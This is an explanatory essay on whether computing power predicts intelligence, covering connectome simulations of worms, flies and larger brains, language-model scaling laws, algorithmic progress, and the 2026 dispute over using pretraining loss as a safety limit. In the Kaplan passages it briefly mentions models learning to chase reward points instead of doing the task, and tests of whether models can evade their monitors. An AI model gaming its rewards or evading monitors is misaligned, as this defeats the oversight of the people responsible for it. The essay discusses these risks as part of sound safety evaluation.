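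Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) simulated about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, taking the connections from a wiring map. They trained the unknown properties of each cell type on film clips until the network could detect motion. The simulated cells then responded much like their real counterparts, although nobody had trained them to do so. Some responded most strongly to movement in particular directions, as the corresponding cells in a fly do. When the researchers scrambled the signs of the synapses or the structure of the wiring, the simulated cells no longer matched the real ones.

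Other groups have simulated the fly's body. The latest version of NeuroMechFly has simulated vision and smell, and it can follow a scent trail while avoiding obstacles. In one test it used Lappalainen's visual network to follow another fly. The virtual fly that Vaxenburg and colleagues published in 2025 has 67 body segments and 102 ways of moving at the joints. It walks, makes rapid turns in flight and steers through winding trenches, but it is controlled by an artificial neural network that learned by practice and by imitating recordings of real flies. Its success is therefore weak evidence about the fly's own wiring, since training can find a way to move the body that no fly uses.

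An untrained model would be a better test. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026) reports behaviour from a map of both the brain and the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. Shiu's model had no nerve cord, so it could predict that a fly would groom but could not move a leg.

### Cats, mice and the counting of parts

In November 2009 a group at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with about 1.6 billion neurons and 9 trillion synapses, run on a Blue Gene supercomputer. This was the simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues that updated synapses only when a spike arrived. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) explained that "cat-scale" referred only to the number of neurons and synapses. The work won the Gordon Bell prize, an award for achievements in high-performance computing.

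Five days after the announcement, Henry Markram wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer. Markram led the Blue Brain project in Lausanne, which had begun in 2005 as a partnership with IBM and simulated small pieces of rat cortex in great detail. According to eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, he wrote that IBM's simulation was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity". Hawking had made a similar comparison with an earthworm 11 years earlier, but Markram explained what was missing. He objected that IBM's neurons were single points without branches or detailed ion channels, that they followed the simplest possible equation, and that the synapses were trivial.

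The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes Modha as saying, before the announcement, that the simulation was "really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function". He regarded it as a scientific instrument. Modha and his critic agreed that having as many parts as a cat's brain did not make the simulation equivalent to one, but they disagreed about whether "cat-scale" was an honest description.

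Seung thought that Markram's attack also cast doubt on Markram's own project, Blue Brain. Its neurons were very realistic, but no one had a connectome of the cortex, so its programmers assumed that neurons connect more or less at random wherever their branches meet. Blue Brain also lacked a clear test of success. Seung observed that the worm had the opposite problem, since its connectome was known but the behaviour of its cells was not. The fly results suggest that, for some behaviours at least, accurate wiring with crude neurons is more useful than guessed wiring with detailed neurons. IBM's simulation had crude neurons and no connectome of the cat. In 2009 Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years, but this did not happen.

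Simulations of rodent brains have since become larger and more closely based on data. Blue Brain's most recent major model, of rat cortex, has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, though the wiring still comes mostly from an algorithm that connects neurons whose branches pass close together. The Allen Institute in Seattle built a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, and tuned it to match recordings from living mice. *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (Allen Institute, 2025) describes a supercomputer simulation of mouse cortex that lets scientists carry out "virtual experiments". These models can help researchers test ideas about how cortex works, but none of them simulates a behaving animal.

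### Human-scale runs and the hardware they need

The largest simulations have as many neurons as a human brain. Yamazaki and colleagues modelled the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, which took 578 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai then simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. Their program ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, mostly because the chips had to wait for data from one another.

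Nobody has a wiring map for a human brain, so the Fudan group worked from brain scans. The scans divide the brain into cubes three millimetres across, each holding about two million neurons on average. The group assigned connections between cubes at random, in proportions taken from the scans, and used fewer than 600 synapses per neuron, well below the usual estimates. The model matched the slow changes in blood flow that a brain scanner measures, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex, but the group had tuned it on measurements of the same kind. It also predicted how strongly volunteers would react to emotional pictures, with a correlation of 0.66. This is some evidence that the model captured something about the volunteers' brains, although a statistical model with far fewer parts might have done as well.

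The hardware needed to run such models in real time is large but obtainable. The table uses Schons's per-neuron figures for the worm and the fly. For the mouse and human, the computing power and memory figures come from the website of Zanichelli and colleagues, and the chip counts come from Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Operations per second | Memory | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 3×10^8 to 3×10^9 | Up to 30 megabytes | An ordinary computer |
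| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 10^11 to 10^12 | Up to 14 gigabytes | A gaming computer |
| Mouse | 70 million | 5×10^15 to 10^16 | 1 to 2 terabytes | About 20 graphics chips |
| Human | 86 billion | 10^19 | 1 to 3 petabytes | About 20,000 graphics chips |

These figures are uncertain. A chart caption in the full review by Zanichelli and colleagues gives only 10^14 FLOP/s for a mouse, 50 to 100 times lower than the website's figure. The lower figure probably assumes a program that updates synapses only when spikes arrive. The human figure of 10^19 is 100 times the top of Carlsmith's main range, because he estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks, not to copy its parts.

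All the figures are for running a finished model and exclude the computation needed to fit it to data, which the review could not estimate. They also assume neurons with at most five compartments and no long-term learning, so a person emulated this way could not form lasting memories. But the largest AI clusters have already passed 10^19 FLOP/s. xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which the review mentions, has a theoretical peak at least ten times higher.

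The review treats the lack of data as a more serious obstacle than the limits on memory and on links between chips. A summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), says the main barrier "is not hardware or algorithms". Researchers lack recordings and wiring maps from the same animal, and they don't know which biological details a model can leave out. They also have no agreed test for a successful emulation, which was Seung's complaint about Blue Brain. The review estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

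### Copying an animal and matching its abilities

Schons disputes the argument, common among critics of brain emulation, that simulating 86 billion neurons must be hopeless if nobody can simulate a worm's 302. He replies that the worm is awkward to record from and that difficulty does not simply increase with the number of neurons. The fly's cells and wiring, for example, have been easier to turn into a working model even though its brain is much larger. He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years, given roughly $100 million. This is an informed guess based on conversations with experts and trends in the technology.

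The worm is an argument against the idea that large enough hardware will produce behaviour by itself. Ordinary computers have been powerful enough to simulate its nervous system for decades, but nobody has reproduced its behaviour, even with modern chips. The equally complicated circuits Hawking describes would therefore not act intelligently unless somebody also found the right way to connect and adjust them.

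None of this implies that a machine must copy a nervous system to be intelligent. Copying is a much stricter test than doing the same job. An emulation of Kasparov would have to make his mistakes, while Deep Blue only had to beat him. Even the worm's best-simulated behaviour is easy to imitate without a connectome. A few lines of code could guide a small robot to the source of a chemical by making it go straight when the concentration has risen and turn when it has fallen.

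People who simulate a worm's nervous system have to measure the parameters of each cell and synapse, or infer them from recordings, because the values must match those of one animal. AlphaZero's programmers measured none, because any parameters that won chess games were acceptable. Faster chips helped the program find such parameters sooner, but they cannot replace measurements or recordings of how a worm's neuron responds.

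## Does computing power predict ability in AI systems?

In 1998 Hawking could fairly say that computers showed no sign of intelligence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

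Programming ability has also grown quickly. METR, a Berkeley organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long tasks would take a human programmer and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives that length as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

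Developers used more compute over those years, but they also changed their training methods and data, so we can't tell from the rise in ability alone how much computing power contributed. It helps to look first at cases where only the compute changed, then at cases where only the method did.

### More compute with the same method

These systems are large language models, neural networks that start by learning to predict text. In this first stage, called pretraining, the network reads a huge body of text and guesses each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Developers measure its error by the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity:

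L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually came next, and so on for n tokens. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If the model gives the last three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is about 1.07. Perplexity is e^L, here about 2.9, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely words.

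In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which described how the loss falls as a network of a given type grows. They trained many models of different sizes and found that, with the best choice of size for each amount of compute C, the loss followed a simple curve:

L = k × C^−0.05

where k is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so it falls by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, about a million times. The curve can't continue forever, since no model can predict text perfectly, but it held over several orders of magnitude. It gave developers a way to forecast a large model's loss from cheap experiments with small ones.

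Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has extended this sort of pattern to intelligence, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes and disputes this claim. The 2020 law does not directly support it, because the law relates compute to prediction error, and researchers still have to find out what a model with a given error can do.

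A small fall in loss can matter a great deal because the gains on each token multiply. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.91 and another 0.76. On a typical guess, the first gives the correct token a probability of about 40% and the second about 47%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the probability the second model gives the whole correct passage is e^15 times the first model's, or about three million times.

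Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models in November 2026, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities he connected with each level. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could work through a problem in written steps and benefit from doing so. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw large gains in mathematics and cybersecurity, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer open mathematical questions.

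Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. He expects new abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. The scaling law lets developers predict the loss but not the abilities. Hawking's argument required predicting abilities, since he expected a certain level of complexity to bring intelligence with it.

### Different methods with the same compute

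The clearest early example of training method affecting ability came from DeepMind. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) compared the company's Gopher with a new model, Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on nearly five times as much text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the two models used about the same compute.

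| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Score on exam questions in 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5×10^23 FLOP | 60% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6×10^23 FLOP | 68% |

The DeepMind team explained the difference with a formula that they fitted to over 400 smaller training runs. For N parameters and D tokens, it is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

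The first term is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little text. For Gopher the penalties are 0.05 and 0.25, so it had far too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. For Chinchilla they are 0.08 and 0.16. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only slightly lower than Gopher's, at 1.94 compared with 1.99, but its exam score was almost eight points higher. Later researchers disputed the exact constants, though developers went on to train models on much more text per parameter.

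Improvements like this, which let a model reach the same ability with less compute, are called algorithmic progress. A model's effective compute is the compute it uses multiplied by the total efficiency gain since a reference year. If methods have become six times as efficient since last year, a model that uses 10^25 FLOP today has an effective compute of 6×10^25 FLOP in last year's terms.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows algorithmic progress almost in isolation because the target and hardware stay the same and only the method may change. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Their 82 improvements together make training 33 times as fast, or a little under sixfold a year over roughly two years. A small model with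 one fixed target may be easier to speed up than commercial models, and some of the tricks may not work at larger sizes.

Measurements of larger models give a similar rate. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given loss had been halving about every eight months, or falling nearly threefold a year. In December 2025, Ho and a different set of colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which measured scores on tests of ability instead of loss. The different measure probably explains part of the gap, since better training after pretraining raises test scores without lowering the loss.

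An improvement of sixfold a year would make a given amount of compute 216 times as effective after three years. A 2026 model that used 5×10^25 FLOP would then match one that used about 10^28 FLOP with the methods of 2023, which is more compute than anyone could have afforded that year.

### Models on a common scale

Comparing many models by compute needs a common measure of ability. The one that researchers use most for this is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single scale. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. When it introduced the index in 2025, it borrowed a formula from psychological testing:

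expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the score rises as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half marks. The values of C and D are those that best fit all the known results, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in ability only under the formula's assumptions. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same gain as a rise from 150 to 160, just as IQ points are not equal units of intelligence.

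On Epoch AI's index of AI ability, the best model of March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 145. GPT-5 scored 150 that August, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 159 in March 2026, about 14 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier. Compute rose too, but a more capable model does not always take more compute to train. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a very large model released six months earlier. GPT-4.5 scores only 137 on Anthropic's own version of the index.

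A chart of many models from many years would still show a strong link between training compute and ability. But newer models tend to have better methods and more carefully chosen data as well as more compute, so a simple correlation overstates the effect of compute. The sixfold estimate separates these effects. It implies that compute should be a fair guide to ability among models made in the same year by similar methods, but a poor one for models made three years apart.

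Training compute excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions, so it is an incomplete guide to ability even among models released at the same time. Reasoning models such as o1 write out long chains of steps before they reply, and the same model can do better on a hard question if it uses more operations. In an analysis of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI noted that companies began to use much more compute for answering at about the same time as they began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and a program rewards the attempts that work. Because both changes came within a few months, it is hard to say how much each one contributed to progress.

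### Perplexity as a measure of progress

Until November 2026, AI companies rarely published their models' losses, since competitors could use them to judge the quality of a company's data and methods. Pachocki broke with that habit on 22 November. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argued that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that the best way to track progress is to measure how good the predictor is. He proposed perplexity as a shared measure and asked developers to agree on limits not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

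Two days later METR published an analysis of the record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

If compute grows by the same factor every year, the 2020 scaling law makes the loss fall by the same percentage every year, so each fall is smaller than the last. By that formula, 2026 was unusual. If OpenAI had started the year at a loss of 0.90 and relied on compute alone, a fall of 0.156 that year would have needed about 45 times as much compute. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. A company can put a larger share of its chips into pretraining, but hardly enough to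 make up that gap, so better methods or better data must account for much of the fall. In a footnote reported by Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the progress to long-term research and investment in compute, with automation of research playing only a part.

There are reasons to be careful with the sevenfold figure. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though the newsletter writer Zvi, who reports this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it. OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. The sample is also all code, and Raschka suggests that some pretraining gains come from working out how much code to put in the training mix. A model trained on more code will predict code better, but not necessarily anything else.

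OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cuts text into longer pieces, each piece is harder to guess, and the loss per token rises even when the model has improved. This could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look sharper than it was. Different tokenisers also make companies' losses hard to compare. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base, which had a loss of 0.819, with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a similar loss, only because it used OpenAI's tokeniser and test sample. Google DeepMind researchers say in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

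Pachocki himself had listed several weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It misses advances outside pretraining, especially the written reasoning that greatly increases what a model can do. Nobody knows the lowest loss possible on a given text. As models approach that minimum, he expects progress to look slower, even though each small reduction in loss brings a larger gain in intelligence.

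Jared Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. His strongest evidence came from OpenAI's models. The figures below are from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the exchange, and the ability scores use Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

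| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores differ less, at 130, 133 and 140.

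Kaplan had two further objections to limits based on loss. Companies could game the measure once limits depended on it, and they might respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase points instead of doing the task. He would rather combine several checks, including ability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based at the companies.

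The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how to interpret them. Zvi interprets OpenAI's record as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Since then, pretraining has improved quickly too. In the most recent part of Anthropic's curve, ability rises as loss falls. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

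### Compute in the 2026 models

Kaplan's article also reported that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available at the time. This figure surprised many people in the field and was lower than public estimates had usually been. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and Kaplan's co-author in 2020, said the same day that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports.

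A rough comparison suggests that ability can grow much faster than training compute. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. If Claude Opus 4.6 used just under 10^26, training compute rose at most fivefold, while the length of the programming tasks rose 180-fold, from 4 minutes to 12 hours. With METR's lower bound of 5 hours, the increase would still be 75-fold.

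Anthropic has not named the models below the 10^26 line. In a LessWrong comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out the strongest models having used more. He guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26 and that the larger Mythos and Fable models may have been above it. If he is right, the best models still took the most compute, and the disclosure mainly concerns those just behind them.

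McCandlish also said that compute remains an important foundation of AI research. A training run uses only part of a company's compute, and the experiments that lead up to it also use a good deal. In the NanoGPT contest, two of the most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, and each of those ideas had to be run before anyone knew it would fail. A company with more chips can try more ideas, so its total compute may be a better predictor of how fast its methods improve than the compute of a single run is of what that model can do.

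### Laws that use training compute

Several laws use the number of operations in training to determine which AI models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced models, applies above 10^26. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the main argument for such rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute is easy to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. They proposed thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

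A compute threshold has to be updated as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need under 2×10^25 in a year and under 10^25 after about 15 months. Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore offsets little more than a year of progress. Raising a threshold to spare small companies has the reverse effect, since it exempts models that are as capable as the ones lawmakers were worried about.

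IT之家 reports that McCandlish called 10^26 a starting point when Anthropic supported SB 53, and said the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. He said a rule based only on 10^26 can miss capable models and has already failed to cover one incident, involving the software platform Hugging Face. He thinks the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

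Some proposals for international agreements depend even more heavily on compute. One, called Plan A and described by the LessWrong user backslashN, is based on the reasoning that governments could safely let algorithmic improvements become public as long as they monitored every cluster of chips big enough to exploit them. If capable models need less than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, smaller clusters would be enough to train them, and governments would have many more clusters to monitor. Developers who already know how to train efficiently would gain the most, so this concern grows as training methods spread, not only as chips do.

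### Parameters and synapses

*Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), a mathematician's essay on what AI means for his profession, puts the largest networks at 10^11 to 10^12 parameters and the human brain at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. By this measure, the largest networks are 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the brain.

Comparing synapses with parameters doesn't rank brains and AI systems by ability. A mouse has about 70 million neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or between 7×10^10 and 7×10^11 synapses in total, which is similar to the number of parameters in the largest language models. Yet those models can write programs and prove theorems, which no mouse can do, and they lack a mouse's ability to cross a garden and evade a cat. Parameter count doesn't reliably rank language models either, as Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and performed worse.

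Counting a network's parameters or a brain's synapses leaves out how often each one is used. If a network with 10^12 parameters produced 100 tokens a second and used every parameter once per token, it would perform 10^14 multiplications a second. That equals the number of events in 10^14 synapses that each receive one spike a second. Many networks do not use every parameter for every token, which makes the parameter count harder to interpret. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for any one token.

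The amount of experience per connection also differs enormously. Mordecki estimates that a large model trains on about 10^13 words or tokens, while a person meets 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood. A network with 10^12 parameters therefore trains on ten tokens for each parameter, whereas a person has at least 100,000 synapses for each word. People also learn from sight, touch and movement, which the word count leaves out, but they still use their connections differently from models. Training fits a large amount of text into relatively few parameters, while a child learns to speak from much less language with many more synapses.

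### Uneven abilities

AI models that do better on one benchmark often do better on others, and Epoch AI's index depends on this tendency to fit its benchmarks well. But there are large exceptions, which a single number for ability, such as an index score or a loss, can hide. In Epoch's analysis of recent progress, three of four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but one based on a programming test called WeirdML did not. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions.

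Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. On 17 November 2026 Epoch AI reported that none of the six models it had tested on real tasks from its own staff met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index. Three days later Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Those two results are hard to place on a single scale of intelligence.

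Part of the explanation, according to Lee, is that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while real jobs connect with other jobs, involve other people and have goals that change along the way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on METR's task lengths with data OpenAI and Google had released on how their staff use AI. He found that models handled much shorter tasks in practice than forecast. He adds that the gap was widening, since the length of task that models completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than predicted.

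In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, objects that METR's best-known chart covers only software and uses a success rate of only 50%. A model that completes 16-hour programming tasks at that rate may still be unable to watch a new film and discuss its plot sensibly. He also thinks much of the recent improvement came from adding tools, such as programs that run or check code, and less from making the models larger.

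Marcus's point about tools applies to the mathematics as well as the programming. Lean can check whether each step of a proof is valid, so a model can make as many attempts as its compute allows without a person reading them. A manager who wants a good report has no comparable tool. This would explain why abilities have grown fastest where a computer can check the answer, and it suggests that extra compute helps less where only people can judge the result. Mordecki, writing eleven days before the Riemann proof, thought that AI could not yet create new theories or pose essentially new problems, but he expected that it eventually would.

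### Sutton's argument and its critics

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the strongest general case for computing power in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin. He described the same sequence in several fields. Researchers build what they know about a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress stalls. Meanwhile, compute gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes their program.

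Sutton's examples included chess, where Deep Blue's search beat programs built around human understanding of the game, and Go, where learning from self-play beat such programs. He saw the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. He thought search and learning were the two kinds of method that seemed to scale without limit with computing power. AlphaZero, which combined them, is a very good illustration, although Sutton's point is a historical generalisation and he chose the cases.

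The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that people were still putting their knowledge into these systems, but in a different place. For example, the networks that succeeded at recognising images have a structure that treats an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. People designed that structure because learning it from examples would have taken far more data and compute. Brooks also objected to how much power these systems use, given that a brain runs on about 20 watts.

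Evidence since then partly supports each of them. Chinchilla beat Gopher on the same compute because people found a better way to use it, and improving methods sixfold each year takes a lot of human ingenuity. But most of these gains are of the type Sutton had in mind. The DeepMind team gave Chinchilla more text to learn from instead of teaching it grammar, and later teams added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, both of which turn extra compute into ability. Sutton can accept that methods matter enormously, because his claim is about which methods last.

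His argument is about the long run, across many research groups and many failed attempts, so it can't predict what a particular machine will do or when a given amount of compute will produce a given ability. It also assumes that a method for using the compute exists. Chess programs can learn from the score given by the rules of the game, language models from the next word in a text, and mathematics systems from Lean's check of their proofs. A robot that has to tidy a kitchen without breaking anything has no signal that is as easy to get in large amounts, and adding chips doesn't by itself provide one.

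## Forecasts of human-level AI based on the brain's computing power

Sutton's argument gives no dates. To get one, forecasters have turned to the brain. They choose the amount of computing power that human-level AI needs, find out how much machines have now, and assume a rate of growth. The wait is then

years = log(required ÷ available) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

Moravec estimated the human brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, while a personal computer of 1997 had a little over 100 MIPS. Personal computers therefore had to become about a million times faster to match the brain, which takes 20 doublings. Moravec reported that computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Counting from 1997, personal computers would match the brain's computing power in 2037, 2027 or 2017 at those respective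 rates.

The forecast date is not very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power, because it depends on the logarithm of that estimate. If a brain needed ten times as much computing power as Moravec thought, machines would need 3.3 more doublings, which would take about five years at the 18-month rate. A different growth rate would lengthen or shorten the whole wait.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

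Moravec asked when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as he estimated the brain has, because he thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate. He expected their successors to pass it within ten years, but thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what any person could do. He predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030.

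The hardware Moravec forecast arrived roughly on time. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, ten times his figure for the brain. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. It does about 10^14 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, which matches his figure. The comparison slightly favors the card, because the buyer still needs the rest of the computer and the card reaches its rated speed only when it does the same operation on many numbers at once. Memory is much further behind. Moravec thought a brain held the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, and the card has about 32,000.

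His forecast about ability is harder to check. He argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster machines, and his evidence came from robot vision, where 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track patches of grey and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He compared advancing computer performance to water slowly flooding a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century, by about 2048.

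That date is still 22 years away, but machines have not gained human abilities in the order Moravec expected. He thought they would prove theorems before they could converse, yet language models could hold a fluent conversation years before they could prove open conjectures. He was right that robots' hands would lag behind, and that learning would replace hand-written rules as computers became more powerful. He was wrong about who would pay for machines to do work that people can do. Companies spend billions of dollars on them because one trained model can serve millions of users.

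Moravec also saw that training a program would take more computing power than running it. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would train a program once and copy it into every robot. The gap turned out to be much larger. xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100 chips is more than 60,000 times as fast as the home graphics card in 32-bit arithmetic.

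Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2×10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, but the 2025 graphics card is still about 200 times too slow. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a $1,000 card will not reach his figure until the 2040s. Most of the error came from the high firing rate he assumed for neurons. At one spike per second, his estimate drops to 10^14, which the 2025 card reaches.

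Kurzweil's date for ability has held up better. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation, by 2029. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which they had told to play a character. The judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's 2002 bet on the question specifies two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass. Still, if his ability date proves right when his hardware date was wrong by about two decades, the ability forecast cannot have depended much on the hardware forecast.

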